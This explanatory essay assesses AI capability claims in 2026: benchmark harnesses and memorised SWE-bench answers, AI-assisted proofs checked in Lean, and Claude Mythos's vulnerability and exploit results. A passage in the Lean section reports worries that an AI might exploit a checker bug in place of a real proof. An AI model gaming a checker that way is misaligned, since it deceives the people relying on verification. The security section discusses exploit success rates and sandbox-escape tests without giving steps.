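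The Duke result is a strong objection against custom harnesses but a weak one against general memory features. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if testers report them clearly. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less fair. A company deciding whether to buy Astra should therefore look at the adapter scores, and someone measuring progress between models should look at the Standard scores.

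### What each side concluded about general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on this as roughly when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It found that Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and called the result a step change. But it did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

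The evidence better supports ARC Prize's view, because a perfect score on 55 games is good evidence about similar games and much weaker evidence about "any skill". Results on other tests were mixed. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad independent measure, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra made up answers less often than Sol, with a hallucination rate of 51% compared with 92%. In 2024, Chollet proposed a better test of AGI, which is whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize is already working on its next benchmark. Astra is five weeks old, so it is too early to judge how much it will matter.

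### Questions to ask of a score

The two records suggest six questions for any benchmark result:

- Were the problems hidden or public?
- Did the models being compared use the same harness?
- What did the run cost?
- How many attempts does the score reflect?
- Does the test contain errors?
- Could the model have seen the answers, or practised on close copies?

A system's score on public problems can greatly overstate its ability. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones. The gap is partly because the public tasks are easier, but another system scored 42% and 43% on the same two sets, so difficulty cannot explain all of it.

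Cost and the number of attempts matter for Astra too. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester. That run was the best of six adapter runs, one at each effort level, and the others scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. In the Standard results, Astra oddly did much better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

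Exposure is harder to detect, because a laboratory can practise on a format without copying any task. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This suggests part of its record came from familiarity with the genre.

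### Wrong tests and leaked answers

Two audits by OpenAI show how errors and exposure can distort a score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

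OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some original fixes. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the answer passes unfair tests that a model without that memory would fail, however well it reasoned.

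OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust because it competes on them, but its audits also reflected badly on its own model and its earlier recommendation.

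### Why a quickly saturated test can still mark an advance

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Although 30% of the tasks are broken, most of the rise remains even under the assumptions least favourable to progress, which are that every early success was on a sound task and that the later model passed every broken one. Success on the sound tasks would then have risen from 33% (23.3 out of 70) to 72% (50.3 out of 70). Leaked answers could account for some of that rise, though OpenAI found far less evidence of them than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

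Fast saturation can also reflect a real improvement. If most tasks in a test depend on the same ability, a model that acquires it will solve most of them at once. ARC Prize saw this in the games, where leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. ARC-AGI-1 scores had barely moved for four years before OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The much broader Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise faster with those models, so o3 had probably improved at more than coloured-grid puzzles.

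## AI proofs in mathematics: from a retracted claim to checked results

Solving an unsolved mathematical problem should be better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because there is no answer key that a model could have seen. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was retracted within days. Thirteen months later a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day.

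### What "open" meant

Weil had relied on a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems and marks each one as open or solved. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems, and had not solved them itself. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a published solution. Weil deleted the post.

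GPT-5 had still done something useful, because a paper that answers an old question in different words can be very hard to find. But Weil had announced the results of a literature search as a discovery. Checking the proofs by computer would not have exposed the mistake, since a theorem that somebody proved years ago is still true. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in computer-checked mathematics generally, a valid proof may answer the wrong question or one that somebody has already answered. On the day of the announcement, a careful reader could have asked who had established that the problems were unsolved. The only basis for that claim was a label on one website, and the site's owner could have explained what it meant.

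### Counting the failures

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Early that year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a success rate for the company's Gemini model. They tried it on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, and it addressed 13. For eight of these, it had found an existing solution, as GPT-5 had. Its solutions to the other five, 0.7% of the problems attempted, seemed to be new.

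Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems for which AI did find new solutions were obscure, and that these solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He therefore helped build a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

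| Test | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 700 conjectures listed as open | 13 addressed, 5 apparently with new solutions |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements drawn from Erdős problems | 9 resolved |
| First Proof, second round | 10 problems already solved in unpublished work | 7 solved by at least one of four systems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 hard open conjectures | 2 solved by the best of five models |

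The last three rows come from Adamczewski and Bloom. The rates range from under 1% to 70%, mainly because the problems differ in difficulty. First Proof used questions that mathematicians had already answered with short proofs, so each was certain to have a solution of manageable length.

Astra solved two problems at a cost of about $10,000 each, counting the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solutions for more than $220,000. Luck seems to have mattered less than the choice of problem. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. The $300 test may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up the budget translating it into Lean.

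One of the additional solutions settled what Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

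### The unit-distance conjecture

By then AI had already solved a more famous problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. Erdős conjectured that even for the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this nearly 80-year-old conjecture.

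Bloom had exposed the October 2025 claim and criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress. But he called this result and the solutions to two other well-known Erdős problems a watershed moment in AI's ability to do meaningful research, because mathematicians had written many papers on all three problems. His opinion is strong evidence because he knows the problems well and had been willing to say when a claim was empty.

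More announcements followed that summer, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic said he had found with Claude. Mathematicians warned against hype in the 2026 *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that the declaration called for transparency and for keeping the field's norms of verification, attribution, openness and human responsibility. The October 2025 claim had failed on attribution, since the credit belonged to the mathematicians whose papers GPT-5 had found.

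### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a few basic axioms and that the proof ends with the statement. Writing such files used to be slow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tao needed a team of volunteers to put one of his results into Lean. AI models can now write millions of lines of Lean.

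The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Lean expert Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that if *n* is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ*. Someone might write this in Lean with the symbol for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error does no harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is dangerous, because a proof of it will pass every check.

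Comparing the statement with the intended problem can take a specialist anywhere from minutes to months. Mathlib, a large library of expert-reviewed definitions and theorems, already contains the definitions needed to state many famous problems, but other problems require new ones. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

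A file can also appear to prove a statement when it doesn't, if it adds an extra axiom, leaves a placeholder where a step should be, or changes the definition of a term in the statement. A tool called Comparator catches these problems. It takes a trusted copy of the statement, confirms that the submission proves exactly that, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

The kernel may have bugs. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them that year, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an AI system do this unprompted. Developers responded by writing more independent checkers, because two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

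In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those, the code omits the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. At most about 250 of the 722 papers had a Lean proof of their main result, and nobody had yet tested many of those systematically. OpenAI has retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

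### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution with a Lean proof.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* specifies that OpenAI's agents had resolved a *forced* version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's official wording allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, so the result may count as a solution. But showing that a fluid can break down under an outside force does not settle whether it can break down without one.

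A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably true, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument for why it is true.

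On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. OpenAI released both arguments. For the third, OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, can be made fully rigorous mathematically. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five outside physicists examined it.

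On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint reports that the physicists had checked that the code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which remained unpublished. The result covers only half of the Millennium problem, which also requires proving that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

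On the day of the announcement, outsiders had no way to check the Yang–Mills claim. Two weeks later there was good reason to believe it, though less than for a simpler statement. Stating in Lean what it means for a quantum field theory to exist requires many definitions, and the main public assurance that those definitions are right came from five people OpenAI had chosen.

### Who checked the Riemann proof

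The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a function called zeta equals zero. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number is very close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

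On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a kind of calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. He credited Claude with working out how long the chain had to be and with most of the crucial steps near the end. He said he was not yet an expert in some of the mathematics Claude had used.

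*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's employer had also gone public on the stock market that week. But few people would expect a serious number theorist to publish files that anyone with a large computer could refute within hours. On the first day, a careful reader could reasonably have given the proof an 80% or 90% chance of being correct, with most of the doubt being about whether the files stated the hypothesis correctly and whether they relied on hidden assumptions.

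The statement turned out to be easy to confirm. Alpöge had used Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, a single short formula. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. It says that wherever zeta is zero, apart from the trivial zeros and the point 1, the real part is 1/2. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one, so the definition excludes that point.)

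On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Two mathematicians ran separate checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtained the same result. Both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the checking programs, and both published what others need to repeat the work.

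### Which reports were out of date

Later articles give conflicting accounts of how far the checking had gone. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* says some checks were still running on 22 November. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, available in early December, treats verification as still to come. It also repeats the claim that the solution would fill 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had withdrawn on 23 November, saying it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

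The mathematicians' own records are more recent than some of this coverage. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted it and that Comparator had confirmed the statements. As of early December 2026, the computer verification is complete for the Riemann Hypothesis and for its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. This extension appears in headlines as the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians sometimes use that name for a broader conjecture, which remains open.

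Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the Clay Institute's conditions for awarding its prize: publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Since Alpöge had released only code and a short note, the institute is unlikely to award the prize before the end of 2028. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), but under these rules it would have done so however good the proof was. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules dated from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

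### How believers and sceptics went wrong

Weil's claim in October 2025 implied that AI could already solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Newer models could do so within a year, but the ten papers that GPT-5 found were no evidence that AI already could. A university that had changed its hiring because of those papers would have been acting on a mistake.

A sceptic in 2026 who assumed that each new announcement would end like that episode would be giving too much weight to who made the claim and too little to how others could check it. Weil's post gave readers a number and the word "unsolved". For the unit-distance result, they had the judgement of the same expert who had debunked his claim, and for the Riemann proof, they had a file they could test themselves.

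The low success rates could also mislead, because the figure of two out of 68 is for a model working alone at $300 a problem. Alpöge, by contrast, worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach. Anthropic has not said how much computing this took. In August, about three months before the proof appeared, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported that a new result from Claude about the zeta function had brought the Riemann Hypothesis no closer to a solution.

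The sceptic's best remaining argument is selection. If laboratories try thousands of problems and announce only the few they solve, the successes are weak evidence about the next problem. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, that people had named this problem in advance as the one to watch more often than any other. That makes selection a much weaker explanation for the Riemann proof than for a solution to an obscure Erdős problem. The success rate is still unknown, though. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, and the number of other failed attempts is not public.

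### What changes in practice

A true theorem may change very little. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that OpenAI's existence proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work. They already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. He thinks a proof of the mass gap could matter more, since it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but he guesses that such a proof is far off. The existence proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

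The Riemann proof has an immediate effect on number theory, where many theorems assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. This will often make no difference to people who use the results. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it always works if the hypothesis is true. Programmers have used a randomised version of the test for decades without a proof of the hypothesis.

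Mathematicians also want to digest a proof, which means learning something from it that they can use elsewhere. Bloom's account of the Erdős solutions gives two examples. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture with a construction based on matrices, but Bloom found it more natural to describe the same idea in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. For another problem, the Lean file proves only that a function with a certain property exists, but the argument also seems to give a specific one. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct, but they call their own explanations placeholders until experts write proper papers.

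Mathematicians have barely begun to digest the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft account, written with the help of three AI models, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Two longer versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, have not yet had a full independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, was "super excited" by the news but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. At a Royal Society meeting in October, other mathematicians complained that the laboratories were publishing papers almost nobody could follow.

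Use of AI in ordinary research is easier to measure. Jin and colleagues had a language model read nearly 33,000 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. The share whose authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics, not just to the wording or code, rose from 1.4% to 14.1%. Over the whole period, the share was nearly 12% in combinatorics and about 2% in the study of equations like Navier–Stokes. Some of the rise may reflect a growing willingness to disclose, but a tenfold increase in under six months is hard to explain that way alone. The study's wider count of open problems that AI helped to solve, 510 in six months, is much less reliable because it repeats the papers' claims.

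The October 2025 announcement gets the grade "no lasting effect" because its central claim failed an independent check. The proofs of autumn 2026 are too recent to qualify for "durable improvement". The most convincing evidence for that grade would be mathematicians outside the laboratories using the new methods to prove other theorems. On 29 November, Axiom announced a first extension of the Riemann proof to a wider class of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three published theorems without proving them, and checkers have not yet confirmed that it states them correctly.

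## Claude Mythos: a claimed leap in finding software flaws

Anyone with a large enough computer could check the Riemann proof, because its author published the files. Claims about software flaws are harder to check, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but it could describe only a small fraction of them. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629.

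### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview was a leap in these skills. Anthropic said the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

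Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to match the model's abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it therefore gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. (Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.) Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days.

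The stated reason for restricting the model was plausible, even though the restriction limited who could test the claim and calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Willison thought so on the day of the announcement, when he wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Readers could confirm the handful of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For some of the others, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. A hash lets anyone check later that the company hasn't changed the document, but it doesn't show whether the document describes a real flaw.

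### 181 exploits in 250 trials

Anthropic's technical post from the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits for part of the Firefox browser 181 times. The company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

According to the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an older version of Firefox, and ran five trials from each group. A trial counted as a full success if Mythos gained enough control to copy a secret file. Because Mythos was given the crashes, the test measured its ability to exploit flaws rather than find them. Anthropic had removed the browser's outer defences, which a real attacker would still have to get past, and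 Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version.

Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, no matter which crashes the model started from. Across the standard test and a version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview could use four different flaws and Opus 4.6 only one.

Opus 4.6 also partly succeeded more often than the headline number suggests. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's charts, reports at least partial success in 84.0% of trials (210) for Mythos Preview and 15.2% (38) for Opus 4.6. So Mythos Preview was ahead by a factor of 90 in complete exploits, 5.5 in trials with any success and 4 in the number of flaws it could use.

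These figures can all describe the same improvement, because an exploit works only if every step works. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 62% of the time will complete fewer than 1% of its exploits, while one that does so 97% of the time will complete about 74%. That is a large change for a potential victim, but the factor of 90 exaggerates how much the model's underlying skill improved.

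### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic gave an early version of the model to outside testers, whom the system card does not name. The model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network had no active defenders. The model failed in a simulation of an industrial control system, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs.

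The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that neither makes nor sells models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the institute found that the April version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of its simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all of its attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (anything from about 7% to 65% would fit), but they show that Mythos Preview could complete a network that no other model had.

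Some tests seemed to disagree because they used different versions of the model. In early outside tests, Mythos Preview performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but several of those tests used the early version, which was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. With o3, by contrast, the model that set the record was stronger than the one customers got.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

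The most widely disputed test came from AISLE, a company that had been selling its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap models could recover much of Anthropic's published analysis. His team gave eight models the function containing a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, to assess. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight identified the whole problem. Another model, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

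Critics replied that Fort had done the hard part for the models by showing them where to look. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Two days after publication, Fort added a test that supports this objection. He gave six models the FreeBSD function as it was before and after its maintainers fixed it, running each model three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code.

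A warning from one of these models was therefore 100% likely if the flaw was there and 67% likely if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than recently patched code. But if a project has 10,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, a model that wrongly flags just 5% of the sound ones will still raise about 500 false alarms alongside the 10 real flaws. One small model did get all six runs right, so false alarms are not inevitable with cheap models.

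Semgrep, which also sells security software, tried the task with less help. In its *Needles and haystacks*, no existing model correctly found the vulnerability when it had to locate the faulty function itself. The models came closer when Semgrep pointed them to the function, but none reliably identified the main problem. Semgrep attributes AISLE's better results to prompts that described how the flaw worked.

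AISLE responded with a stronger test, described in *System Over Model*. Its tool used small models to scan an entire codebase, without anyone choosing the code by hand, and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so the new FreeBSD bugs that the tool found and maintainers confirmed are better evidence. Vidoc Security also claims that public models could reproduce, or at least make progress on, several of Anthropic's findings.

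These results are consistent if the system around a model, called a harness, matters a great deal. A good harness can choose the code, repeat the search and filter out false alarms, so a company with one could already find many serious flaws without Mythos Preview. The same tests provide much less evidence about exploits, because Fort asked models to explain how an attack might work but not to carry one out. He accepted that Mythos Preview was probably ahead of other models in the most inventive part of exploit work.

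### A clear gain in exploits, a less certain one in discovery

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence in June reached a similar conclusion. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using much the same method as Epoch's general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. GPT-5 had been within two months of its trend on most reasonable baselines. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had built one of them, but the others included the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

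This index mostly measures exploitation. To measure discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase might reflect a better model, but Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous search. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

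One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to holding effort constant, since each model got the same number of runs, though not at the same cost. Carlini and colleagues ran both models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. At the highest level, which means complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 caused none and Mythos Preview caused ten.

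Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the practical gains in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, both of which would save time for the people who check the findings.

A careful reader could have worked out much of this on 7 April. The fixed flaws were real, old and in heavily tested software, and the Firefox test showed a large gain in exploiting flaws, though under easier conditions than a real attack. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws had much less support, because Anthropic's contractors had reviewed only 198 reports. A few flaws chosen after a large search also didn't show how productive the model usually was. The run that found the famous OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody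 could have known in advance which run would find it, and a thousand runs had cost just under $20,000. The reader might reasonably have given the announced capability a 65% chance of becoming at least a durable improvement, with most of the doubt about whether maintainers could keep up.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list, and The Decoder gives the number of candidates and reviews behind them. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) provides the November totals.

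| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 (ledger) | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 421 (dashboard) or 202 (ledger) | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6.1% | 8.8% (ledger) | 12.4% |
| Fixed, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.6% or 0.8% | 1.7% |

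A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before a person has looked at it. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they had reviewed by November. That rate can't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic hires the six firms that do most of the reviewing, so they are not fully independent.

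Garrity doubted the confirmation rate, then 91.4%, partly because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an entry can count as withdrawn just because someone edited its details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But Garrity was right that the records needed work. The dashboard and the ledger gave different numbers of fixes, and in November three of Anthropic's totals fell, including the number of reports, mainly because Anthropic found that many reported findings were duplicates.

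Press summaries introduced further errors. Security firms and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 serious candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 90.6% of them, or about 1,587, but Techzine wrote in May that the firms had "verified" 1,752.

### How serious were they?

In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, the two most serious levels, but they accepted that rating for only 62.4%, or about 1,093. Of the findings that were not false alarms, they downgraded nearly a third.

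Maintainers were stricter still. Among findings in the September ledger that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels, while maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. But they had rated only some of the flaws, usually those with a published security notice, so the 51.3% figure may not apply to the rest.

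The number of serious flaws is still large. A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, could have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The maintainers' fix removed that risk for anyone who installed it. Overrating makes severity ratings less useful to maintainers deciding which reports to read first.

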